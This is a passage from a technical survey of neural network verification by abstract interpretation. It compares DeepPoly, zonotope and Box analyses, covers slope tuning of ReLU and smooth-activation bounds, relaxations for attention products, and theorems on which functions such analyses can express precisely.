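The 2019 paper explicitly forbids this combination. It requires the stored intervals to contain every point that satisfies the linear bounds, and y ≥ x allows y to be as low as l. Under this requirement, the intervals exclude no point that the linear bounds allow, so both definitions give the same set. The definitions differ only when an analysis stores an interval tighter than its linear bounds imply. Yang and colleagues do this after their linear-programming step, and then intersect γ(a) with the intervals.

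#### A ReLU that depends on two inputs

DeepPoly does not have a best ReLU transformer in general, even when the intervals are counted. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], let the affine layer compute z = x₁ + x₂, and let y = ReLU(z). The bounds on y may refer to x₁, x₂ and z, but since z equals x₁ + x₂ at every point of the element, any such bound is equivalent to a linear function of x₁ and x₂.

Both of these upper bounds are sound:

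y ≤ 1 + x₁ and y ≤ 1 + x₂.

The first inequality, y ≤ 1 + x₁, holds in both cases. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then y = 0, and 1 + x₁ is never negative. If x₁ + x₂ > 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1 + x₁ because x₂ ≤ 1. The second inequality follows by symmetry.

Suppose a best transformer existed, and let U be its linear upper bound on y. Its output has to contain the true results and lie inside the outputs with the two bounds above. At the corners of the input square, this means:

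| (x₁, x₂) | True y | Smaller of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂ | Condition on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | U ≥ 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | U ≥ 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | U ≤ 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | U ≤ 0 |

The values of a linear function at two opposite corners of a square sum to twice its value at the centre, so both pairs of opposite corners have the same sum. But the conditions require a sum of at least 2 for the first pair and at most 0 for the second, so no such U exists.

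The upper end of the interval for y must be at least 2, because y reaches 2, so the interval cannot restrict y to 0 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1). DeepPoly therefore has no best ReLU transformer under either definition. The monograph's conclusion is right, but its argument from intersections does not prove it.

DeepPoly's usual chord for this neuron is y ≤ (z + 2)/2, which equals 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two bounds above. It is the lowest sound bound in z alone. With x₁ and x₂ available, it is one of infinitely many minimal bounds,

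y ≤ 1 + cx₁ + (1 − c)x₂ for c between 0 and 1,

and none of them lies below all the others.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the convex hull of an affine neuron followed by a ReLU over a box of any dimension. In this example, its upper faces are 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. With d inputs, the hull needs up to ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" upper bounds. That is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 1.8 million for twenty, while DeepPoly can store only one. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use a fast search to find the most useful of these bounds at a given point, and their propagation algorithm replaces the chord with it when this helps.

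### Comparison with zonotopes

Neither the zonotope domain nor the DeepPoly domain contains the other, as the hexagon and the trapezoid from the introduction show. But for a single unstable ReLU, DeepPoly can represent every sound zonotope band, because a band is a pair of bounds with equal slopes. DeepPoly's own two shapes are triangles, which are not zonotopes because they have no centre of symmetry.

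The shape DeepPoly picks never has a larger area than the DeepZ band. Its area is the smaller of u and −l, multiplied by their average, while the band's area, −lu, is the smaller multiplied by the larger. The two areas are equal only when u = −l. For x₄ in the example, the area is 0.3 for DeepPoly, 0.35 for DeepZ and 0.175 for the triangle relaxation.

One shape can have a smaller area without lying inside the other. When DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ 0, it allows the point (u, 0), which lies below the band, but excludes the negative values of y that the band allows. Either analysis can therefore give the tighter bound on a later neuron, as with |x| on [−1, 3].

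If DeepPoly used the DeepZ slope for both bounds of every unstable ReLU, back-substitution would give the same intervals as the zonotope analysis, because each ReLU would contribute an independent error of the same size in both. This explains why Fast-Lin, which propagates parallel linear bounds, proves the same properties as DeepZ. For ReLU networks, DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ comes from being able to use different slopes for the two bounds.

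### The 2019 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the same robustness property and the same images as DeepZ, with changes of at most ε per pixel, but left out images that the network misclassified. They compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on a network with 610 hidden neurons, running each tool on a single thread, and it was both the fastest and the most precise. For the larger networks they compared it only with DeepZ. Some of the results were:

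| Data | Network (hidden neurons) | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected (1,810) | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | Fully connected (4,106) | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST | Sigmoid (3,010) | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST | Tanh (3,010) | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected (7,178) | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST | Convolutional (34,688) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
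| MNIST | Convolutional (34,688) | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The gaps are widest on the sigmoid and tanh networks. The two analyses use the same band whenever an input interval contains zero in its interior, so these gaps should come from neurons whose inputs stay on one side of zero, where DeepPoly can use the chord.

DeepPoly's advantage was much smaller on the large convolutional networks, which were trained with DiffAI to be easy to verify. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ proved slightly more. DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks but slower on convolutional ones. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly took more than five minutes per image and DeepZ about 40 seconds. A convolutional neuron depends on only a few neurons in the layer before it, and DeepZ's implementation made better use of this.

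Singh and colleagues also measured how many neurons could take both signs according to each analysis. DeepPoly found fewer on the two networks they examined. Its ReLU rule is exact for all other neurons, so each tighter interval can remove a source of error in later layers.

In the last experiment, Singh and colleagues proved that the small MNIST network correctly classifies one image of a 3 after any pixel changes of up to 0.001 followed by any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images contained too many spurious ones, so the proof failed. They therefore divided the range into 220 slices of half a degree and enclosed each slice in its own box. To keep the boxes small, they computed each one from 300 narrower ranges of angles. DeepPoly verified all 220 boxes, and the whole proof took about eight minutes.

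## Choosing a transformer when none is best

Zonotopes and DeepPoly have no best transformer for an unstable ReLU. No sound output lies inside all the others, so a verifier has to choose among them. A common shortcut is to take the one with the smallest area. A slower but more precise method is to search for the output that gives the tightest bound for the property being verified.

### Area and its limits

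The unstable neuron in the example network computes y = ReLU(x) for x in [−0.7, 0.5]. The table gives each shape's area in the (x, y) plane and the lower bounds the shape implies for three expressions. The true minimum of each expression is 0, since y − x equals ReLU(−x) and y − x/2 equals |x|/2.

| Shape | Area | y | y − x | y − x/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.60 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| DeepPoly with y ≥ x | 0.42 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.35 |
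| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 0.35 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| DeepPoly with y ≥ 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Triangle | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither zonotopes nor DeepPoly's linear bounds can represent the triangle. Of the other shapes, DeepPoly with y ≥ 0 has the smallest area. It gives the true minimum of y, but only a looser lower bound of −0.5 for y − x. DeepPoly with y ≥ x has a larger area but gives the true minimum of y − x. For y − x/2, the zonotope gives a tighter lower bound than either DeepPoly shape.

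Area is a misleading measure because a lower bound on a linear expression depends only on the point of the shape where that expression is smallest. Box has twice the area of DeepPoly with y ≥ 0, yet the three lower bounds are the same because Box's extra area lies above the chord. Area in this plane also doesn't reflect how x depends on other neurons.

Minimising area still has some justification. It never selects a shape that strictly contains another candidate, because the inner shape has a smaller area. But when neither shape contains the other, a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better bound.

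For the example network, let the lower bound be x₆ ≥ λx₄ with λ between 0 and 1. Back-substitution then gives

o₀ − o₁ ≥ 1.5 − (1 − 2λ)x₁ − (1 + 2λ)x₂.

The minimum of the right side over the input square is 0.2 − 0.2λ for λ up to 1/2, and 0.8 − 1.4λ for larger λ. With λ = 0 the bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum, and with λ = 1 it is −0.6. Any λ below 4/7 proves the property. The area rule gives λ = 0, which is the best value here but would give the loosest lower bound on x₆ − x₄.

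### Tuning the slopes for each property

α-CROWN makes this choice separately for each property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, gave every unstable ReLU its own lower bound y ≥ αx, with α between 0 and 1. Every such bound is sound: if x is positive, αx is at most x, and if x is negative, αx is at most 0. The search can therefore stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

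The search adjusts the slopes to raise the lower bound on the output that the verifier needs for its proof. For fixed slopes, back-substitution gives a linear function of the inputs, and the bound is the minimum of this function over the input set, which has a simple formula. (The formula in the paper swaps the minimum and maximum over α.) The search uses projected gradient ascent, which moves each slope in the direction that improves the bound and resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint.

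Suppose the search starts at λ = 1 in the example network and uses a step size of 0.5. The bound changes at a rate of −1.4 there, so the first step moves λ to 0.3 and raises the bound from −0.6 to 0.14. This already proves the property. Three more steps move λ to 0.2, 0.1 and 0, where the bound reaches 0.2.

The best slope can lie between 0 and 1. For y − x/2 in the table, λ = 1/2 gives the true minimum, 0. The bound y ≥ λx is a weighted average of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, with weights 1 − λ and λ. By linear-programming duality, the best weights give the same lower bound as using both inequalities at once. Salman and colleagues had proved for whole networks that, if the input intervals of all ReLUs are fixed, optimal slopes give the same output bounds as a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU.

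Slope tuning can even give tighter bounds than that linear program because it can also change the input intervals. The interval of a ReLU in a later layer depends on the slopes in earlier layers, so tuning those slopes can narrow the interval and tighten the chord. A linear program can't treat the intervals as variables, since the problem would no longer be linear. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, slope tuning soon gave tighter bounds than the linear program built from the initial intervals. A new linear program built from the tuned intervals was only slightly tighter.

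Slopes are "optimal" here if no other slopes give a tighter bound on one expression over one input set. This is a weaker property than being a best transformer, which would give the tightest bound on every expression. Gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find optimal slopes, because the bound is a complicated function of the slopes when the intervals also vary.

#### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues used the tuned bounds in a complete branch-and-bound verifier and tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. On the deepest network, their verifier took 82 seconds on average and timed out on 1.6% of properties. BaBSR, an older verifier that solved linear programs, took 2,855 seconds on average and timed out on 54%. Their verifier also used a GPU to process hundreds of subproblems at once, so these times do not isolate the effect of tuning the slopes.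 On the hardest problems for the smallest network, another GPU verifier without slope tuning was about as fast, taking 628 seconds to their verifier's 634.

Back-substitution also fails to detect contradictory assumptions during branch and bound. When the verifier assumes that one ReLU's input is negative and another's is positive, back-substitution uses the matching linear pieces without checking whether any network input satisfies both. Xu and colleagues prove that the search can therefore remain undecided even after splitting every ReLU. Their verifier occasionally solves a linear program to detect these contradictions.

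The gain from slope tuning without splitting is also limited. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, considers an analysis that solves linear programs with triangle relaxations for every intermediate interval as well as for the output. Slope tuning can't give tighter bounds than this analysis, because both relax each ReLU separately. The largest perturbation this analysis can certify is still usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the largest a complete verifier can.

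Tuning slopes and measuring error by area both remain standard. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes state-of-the-art verifiers as using an optimisable slope between 0 and 1, and defines the relaxation error of a ReLU as the area between its linear bounds and its graph. However, Singh and colleagues point out in their monograph that minimising this area does not give optimal precision.

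### Searching for a transformer during program analysis

*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) extends this kind of search from neural networks to ordinary programs. It covers domains whose shapes are defined by linear inequalities, such as zones and octagons. Zones bound the differences between pairs of variables, and octagons also bound their sums. Such domains can have best transformers for linear assignments, but computing the best output requires solving one linear program per constraint, so existing libraries often use looser formulas.

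One of their examples is the assignment x := x − y, where the analysis already knows that

x ≤ 10,  1 ≤ y ≤ 11,  x − y ≤ −1,  x + y ≤ 21.

The new value of x is at most −1, by the third constraint. An existing library uses only the intervals for x and y and returns 10 − 1 = 9. Averaging the two bounds with a weight λ between 0 and 1 gives

x − y ≤ 9(1 − λ) − λ = 9 − 10λ.

Every λ in this range gives a sound bound. The search starts at λ = 0, the library's value, and moves to 0.3, 0.6 and then 1. This lowers the bound from 9 to 6, 3 and −1.

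In general, the parameters are Lagrange multipliers, which are non-negative weights on the constraints that relate variables. Soundness follows from weak duality, because adding non-negative multiples of valid constraints to an expression and then minimising over the variables' intervals never gives more than the true minimum. The slope α of a ReLU is likewise a weight on the constraint y ≥ x.

The user can choose the objective, such as making every bound as tight as possible or reaching a given bound. In the second case, a penalty falls to zero once the analysis has proved the bound. The number of gradient steps controls the running time. The method keeps the best result so far, so an extra step never makes the output of a transformer call worse.

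For linear assignments, Gomber and colleagues prove that the family contains the most precise output the chosen constraints can express. In zones and octagons, this is the output of the best transformer in the defined sense. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find it. For quadratic assignments, the family may not contain the best output.

They tested the method on 57 programs, none of them neural networks. With five gradient steps per transformer call, it found all 237 of the most precise invariants, which are constraints that hold whenever the program reaches a given point. This took 72 seconds with zones and 111 with octagons, compared with 230 and 350 seconds for solving the linear programs. The existing library took about 20 seconds but gave weaker results. Randomly sampling the parameters for a similar running time did not improve on the starting point.

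The method can also treat several assignments as one. One program starts with x = 30 and y = 10 and repeatedly runs x := x + y followed by y := 2y. The difference x − y is still 20 after each iteration, but an octagon analysis loses this fact between the two assignments, even with the best transformer for each. Analysing the two assignments together preserves it.

### Tangents and chords for smooth activations

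A smooth activation has a range of minimal bounds, even for a single neuron. Sigmoid is concave on [1, 3], so its chord there is a lower bound. No linear lower bound in x alone can be higher, because it would exceed the curve at one of the ends. But every tangent to the curve on this interval is a sound upper bound, and none lies below all the others.

| Upper bound | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 3 | Area above the chord |
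|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 1 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.172 |
| Tangent at 2 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.078 |
| Tangent at 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.131 |
| Sigmoid itself | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.052 |

The tangent at the midpoint has the smallest area. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and a sound upper bound cannot be below the curve there. But if the verifier only needs an upper bound on y, the tangent at 3 is better because it gives the true maximum.

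On an interval that contains zero, sigmoid and tanh are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the steepest useful upper bound passes through the left end of the curve and touches the curve again near x = 0.92, with slope 0.204. The flattest touches the curve at x = 2, with slope 0.105. DeepPoly and DeepZ use the flatter slope for both bounds, which preserves the range of y but does not give the smallest area.

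Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, turned this choice into a search that works for almost any activation f. The parameter is the slope m. For the upper bound, the method moves the line mx up by

b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

The line mx + b(m) is at least f(x) everywhere on the interval, so every slope m gives a sound upper bound. The lower bound uses the minimum of f(x) − mx instead of the maximum.

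To find b(m), it is enough to check the ends of the interval and the points where the slope of f equals m. Sigmoid, tanh and ELU have formulas for these points. GELU and many other functions do not, so the method encloses f between two piecewise linear functions and uses them in the search. Making these functions sound requires only a bound on how steep f can be.

Some slopes are not worth trying. If an upper bound is steeper than every part of the upper edge of the graph's convex hull, we can rotate it clockwise about its left end until its slope matches the steepest part of that edge. The line stays sound and is lower everywhere else on the interval. A similar argument rules out slopes that are too flat, so Kern and colleagues search only between these limits. They start from the slopes that give the smallest area between the bounds, which they call only locally optimal, and then tune them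 using the gradient of the output bound, as α-CROWN does.

The table compares the method with α-CROWN on 100 images per network. It lists how many robustness properties each verifier proved before and after tuning.

| Data and activation | α-CROWN | Kern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | 27 → 33 | 29 → 33 |
| MNIST, tanh | 10 → 20 | 16 → 21 |
| MNIST, GELU | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |
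| CIFAR-10, GELU | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 |

The two methods were equal for sigmoid. The largest gap was for LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x). α-CROWN breaks functions into elementary operations when it has no custom bounds for them, and the gap is consistent with the loss from composing transformers. On the MNIST network with GELU, the new method took 5,794 seconds in total, and α-CROWN took 3,488. An attack found counterexamples for all but 92 of the images, so at most 17 provable properties remained unproved.

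### Planes for products

Attention layers multiply neurons together. Each input word has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much the second word influences the layer's output for the first. (Networks built from these layers are also called transformers, but the name is unrelated to abstract transformers.) A dot product is a sum of products qk, so a verifier that uses linear bounds needs planes above and below the surface z = qk.

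Let q lie in [q₁, q₂] and k in [k₁, k₂]. Both (q − q₁)(k − k₁) and (q₂ − q)(k₂ − k) are never negative. Multiplying them out gives two lower bounds:

- qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁
- qk ≥ k₂q + q₂k − q₂k₂

Two upper bounds follow in the same way. When both factors range over [−1, 1], the lower bounds are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. Any weighted average of them is also sound, and which average is best depends on the expression:

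| Lower bound for qk | qk | qk + q + k | qk − q − k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −q − k − 1 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 (equal weights) | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| q + k − 1 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| True minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No single plane is best, by the same corner argument as for DeepPoly's ReLU with two inputs. A best plane would have to be at least 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to match both original planes, but at most −1 at the other two corners to be sound.

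Comparing volumes, the natural counterpart of comparing areas, does not settle this choice. The volume under a plane over a given rectangle depends only on the plane's height at the centre, and all the averages have the same height there. The plane with equal weights therefore leaves the same volume below the surface as either original plane.

#### Rewriting the choice as a ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express this choice through a ReLU. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, then at each point the higher of them is

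max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This bound is tighter than either plane but not linear. Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound α(L₂ − L₁) gives a single plane, (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. This plane is sound for every α between 0 and 1 because it is a weighted average of two sound bounds. The paper states the bounds for all real q and k, but they hold only within the given intervals. Liu and colleagues' baseline, an earlier method, always uses α = 0.

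One of their two ways of choosing α copies DeepPoly's area rule, setting α to 0 or 1 according to the range of L₂ − L₁. But if the verifier computes this range from the same intervals for q and k, its ends are ±(q₂ − q₁)(k₂ − k₁). The two areas are then always equal, so the rule as described gives no reason to choose either plane. Any gain must come from other details, such as how the program breaks ties or bounds L₂ − L₁.

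The optimising version uses gradients to tune all the α's, with a smooth function of the margin as its objective. The margin is the lower bound on how far the correct class's output exceeds every other output, and tuning stops as soon as the margin is positive. As with α-CROWN, "optimal" means that α works best for a single verification task, not that it makes the transformer best.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,400 tasks with ten networks that classify text as positive or negative. Each task was to find how far the vector for one word could change without changing the classification. With one attention layer, the results were close to the baseline's. With six layers, the rule-based version certified changes up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline did, and the optimising version up to 3.6 times. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline in a few cases, and the optimising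 version in one.

The rule-based version took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and the optimising version took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. On the six-layer networks for film reviews, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 974. Liu and colleagues also note that the region around a word's vector may contain few real words' vectors, so a larger certified region does not necessarily cover more realistic changes to the text.

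## When a whole network can be analysed exactly

An analysis can lose precision in the hidden layers and still return the tightest possible output bounds. Box does this for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This depends on the network as well as the function, and many networks compute the same function. So for a given function, we can ask whether a given analysis always finds the true output range on at least one network that computes it.

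Baader and colleagues turn this into a definition. A network h encodes a function f if h(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain. An analysis of h is precise if, for every input box B, the output interval it computes is

[min f(B), max f(B)].

An analysis can express f precisely if at least one finite ReLU network encodes f and has a precise analysis.

Precision is much weaker than exactness, because the analysis starts only from boxes and has to match only the final interval. Spurious points in the hidden layers affect precision only if they widen that interval. For a network with one output, a Box analysis is precise when its layer-by-layer result equals that of the best Box transformer for the whole network.

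Take the function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. Two networks for it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)  and  1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], Box bounds the first by [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. In the second, the inner ReLU gives [0, 2], subtracting this from 1 gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts that to [0, 1]. The resulting output bound is [0, 1], which is the true range.

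### Box can come arbitrarily close

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and let δ be any positive number. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that there is a ReLU network whose Box analysis returns, for every box B in the domain, an interval whose lower and upper ends are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on B.

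The proof divides the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. At each input, a slice contributes the part of its height that lies below the graph of f, so the contributions add up to f, apart from a constant. Every contribution is smallest where f is smallest and largest where f is largest. Adding their separate ranges therefore gives the range of f, so Box loses no precision even though it does not track how the slices depend on each other.

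Each slice becomes a subnetwork whose output stays between 0 and 1, even under Box analysis. Box computes exactly 1 for a slice if f lies well above it on all of B, and exactly 0 if f lies well below it there. Errors can come only from slices near the minimum or maximum of f on B, at most two at each end, and each is wrong by at most δ/2.

The subnetwork for a slice uses a fine grid over the domain. For every block of grid cells on which f is high enough, it contains a bump, a small network that equals 1 on the block and drops to 0 before the next grid points. The subnetwork outputs the sum of the bumps, capped at 1. If B fits into one of the blocks, the bump for that block contributes exactly 1. The other bumps cannot be negative, so the capped sum is exactly 1, however loosely Box bounds them.

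One of the paper's examples is f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], with five slices and δ = 1.6. For x in [−1, 1], Box returns [−2, 1.2], while the range of f is [−2, 2]. The upper bound is below the maximum of f because Box bounds the network, which only approximates f.

These networks are enormous. A grid with ten cells per side has 55 possible intervals on each axis, so a 784-pixel image could need up to 55⁷⁸⁴ bumps per slice, or about 10¹³⁶⁴. Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to other activations, including sigmoid, tanh and ELU. The activation, or some small network built from it, must never decrease and must level off on both sides. Their construction is also exponential.

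They also show that there is unlikely to be a general, efficient way to convert networks into ones that Box can analyse to within δ. Running Box on the converted network would approximate the output range of the original, which they proved is NP-hard. So even someone who already has a robust network may find it hard to construct an equivalent one that Box can verify.

### Why Box cannot be precise for |x|

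However, Mirman and colleagues proved that when no tolerance is allowed, no ReLU network for |x| has a precise Box analysis. Their proof covers any number of inputs, but it is quite short for one input.

Any network that computes |x| outputs 1 at x = −1 and at x = 1. For each such network, we want an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) for which the Box result contains 1, although |x| stays below 1 there. More generally, let v be any neuron that has the same value y at −1 and at 1, and suppose an affine function or a ReLU computes v from earlier neurons u₁, …, uₙ.

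1. Let mᵢ be the average of uᵢ's values at −1 and 1. Applying the operation to m₁, …, mₙ gives y again. For an affine function, the result is the average of two equal numbers. For a ReLU, the two inputs are either equal or both at most 0, and their average gives the same output.
2. For each i, some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) has Box bounds on uᵢ that contain mᵢ. If uᵢ takes different values at −1 and 1, then mᵢ lies strictly between them, and uᵢ still passes through mᵢ on a slightly shorter interval. If the two values are equal, uᵢ is an earlier neuron of the same kind as v, so we already know the claim for it.
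3. The smallest interval containing all of these intervals is still strictly inside (−1, 1). Box bounds never shrink when the input interval grows, so they now contain every mᵢ. Since Box lets neurons vary independently, it must allow all the mᵢ at once, and its bounds for v contain y.

For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one such interval is [−½, ½], where Box returns [0, 1].

The argument rules out exact Box analysis for every continuous function of one variable that both rises and falls. Such a function takes some value at two points and stays strictly above or strictly below it in between. Box's output will include that value for some interval where the function does not reach it.

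#### Three points that Box cannot fully verify

Mirman and colleagues apply this to a classifier with a single input. The points −2 and 2 are in the negative class, and 0 is in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the classifier could be robust around each point at every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer achieves this by computing 1 − |x|.

Box cannot prove it for all these radii with any ReLU network. The network's output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the argument above, Box's output bounds would then include 0 for some input interval strictly inside (−1, 1), and the proof would fail at some radius below 1.

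This is consistent with the approximation theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, a close enough approximation of 1 − |x| gives a network that Box can verify, but no single network works for all of these radii.

The limit is much stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1. With at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, Box cannot prove robustness at radius α for any such network, however wide. Nine points are enough for α = ½. Each change of class needs a change of slope, and in a single layer a ReLU that starts to rise keeps rising. At one end of the row of points, many large slopes must cancel, but Box adds up their sizes. A second layer can avoid this by capping the rise, as in the network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

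### Functions of one variable

Baader and colleagues extended the question from Box to tighter analyses in 2023. They considered continuous piecewise-linear functions, which are exactly the functions that ReLU networks can encode.

Box can express all **monotone functions** precisely. We write an increasing function as a constant plus a sum of steps, one for each sloping piece, and build each step from two nested ReLUs as above. Each step contains x only once, so Box finds its true range. Every step has its minimum at the left end of the input interval and its maximum at the right end, so adding the ranges is also precise. For a decreasing function, we subtract the steps.

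**Convex functions.** DeepPoly can express these if it always uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 for an unstable ReLU. The network is a constant plus positive multiples of ReLUs, each of which is 0 at the function's minimum and rises away from it. To see why the bounds are precise, look at both of them:

- The chord of each ReLU meets its graph at both ends of the input interval. The sum of the chords therefore meets f at both ends, and a convex function has its maximum at an end.
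- If the input interval contains the minimum of f, replacing every unstable ReLU by 0 leaves a function that is nowhere below that minimum. If the interval lies to one side, this replacement leaves the straight line that continues f from the end nearest to the minimum, and f is smallest at that end.

For |x|, this network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The formula 2·ReLU(x) − x also gives |x|, but analysing it on [−1, 1] with the lower bound y ≥ 0 gives a minimum of −1. The triangle relaxation also includes y ≥ x and gives the true minimum, 0. In general, the direction of each ReLU does not matter for the triangle relaxation, so it can exactly analyse 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks of this kind for a convex function with n − 1 bends, compared with only one for DeepPoly with y ≥ 0.

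An analysis that always uses the lower bound y ≥ x can express the same functions, because ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) and replacing each ReLU this way exchanges the two lower bounds. The theorem does not cover the usual area rule, which switches between the two bounds and can make the analysis imprecise, as the earlier example of |x| on [−1, 3] showed.

The table summarises which piecewise-linear functions each analysis can express precisely.

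| Analysis | All | Monotone | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, Box | No | Yes | No |
| One input, DeepPoly with a fixed lower bound | Open | Yes | Yes |
| One input, triangle | Open | Yes | Yes |
| One input, all ReLUs of a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several inputs, triangle | No | No | No |

For functions that are both monotone and convex, every entry is "yes" for functions of one input and "no" for functions of several. The two open entries concern functions such as zigzags. The later work on joint analyses, discussed below, does not settle them.

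### The maximum of two numbers

The last row of the table comes from the function max(x, y), which is monotone and convex. One ReLU is enough to encode it:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

Let x and y range over [0, 1]. Then x − y ranges over [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper bound is ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. This gives

max(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1. At that point the ReLU's input is 0, where the triangle allows any output up to 0.5. It can't rule these outputs out because it uses only the range of x − y, and a difference of 0 also occurs at points where y is small.

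Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids the problem, however deep or wide:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a small square on which every ReLU either keeps its sign or switches exactly at x = y.
2. On this square, every switching ReLU acts on a function that is 0 when x = y and linear on each side. Sums and compositions of such ReLUs simplify to a linear term plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y). These simplifications never make the triangle analysis less precise.
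3. The whole network therefore reduces to b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y). The only function of this form that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. On a square with side s centred on the line x = y, the triangle's upper bound for this network is too high by s/2. The original network does no better.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU that uses only its own input interval. The theorem therefore also covers Box, zonotopes with the usual bands, and DeepPoly with any choice of slopes. Researchers call this kind of limit the single-neuron convex barrier. Salman and colleagues had observed it in experiments on many networks, whereas the theorem shows that it applies to every network that computes max.

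The failure is surprising because monotone functions are easy to bound on a box. The minimum is at the lowest corner and the maximum at the highest, so two evaluations are enough. An analysis that treats max as one operation, as verifiers do for max pooling, returns [0, 1]. The impossibility theorem rules out only zero error. The approximation theorem applies to functions of several inputs, so for any chosen tolerance, some ReLU network has Box bounds within that tolerance of the true range of max.

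### Four ways to treat a ReLU layer

To get past the single-neuron barrier, an analysis has to use information about several neurons at once. Singh and colleagues distinguish four general constructions for a non-linear layer:

- **Single-neuron:** apply a transformer to each neuron separately, always starting from the shape before the layer, and intersect the results.
- **Sequential:** process the neurons one after another, passing the output shape of each step to the next.
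- **Multi-neuron:** split the layer into groups, which may overlap, process each group with one transformer, and intersect the results.
- **Layerwise:** process the whole layer with one transformer.

The earlier example that computes ReLU(x) twice shows the differences. The outputs are again r and s, x ranges over [−1, 1], and each step uses the best polyhedral transformer. The true value of r − s is 0.

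| Construction | Bounds on r − s |
|---|---|
| Single-neuron | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Sequential, r first | [0, 0.5] |
| Sequential, s first | [−0.5, 0] |
| Multi-neuron, r and s in one group | [0, 0] |
| Layerwise | [0, 0] |

The single-neuron construction lets r and s vary independently in their triangles, so either can exceed the other by 0.5. In the sequential construction, only the neuron processed first can exceed the other by that much. Joint treatment takes the convex hull of the true triples (x, r, s), which all satisfy r = s, so every point in the hull satisfies it too.

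Verifiers usually use the single-neuron construction because a GPU can process all neurons in parallel. The groups in the multi-neuron construction can also be processed in parallel, but each one takes more work. Using more or larger groups tightens the bounds. The sequential construction can't run in parallel, and its result depends on the processing order.

For max(x, y), joint treatment removes the error completely. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write a = x − y and b = y for the inputs of the layer and c for ReLU(a). For x and y in [0, 1], the convex hull of the possible triples (a, b, c) has two upper bounds on c:

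c ≤ 1 − b  and  c ≤ a + b.

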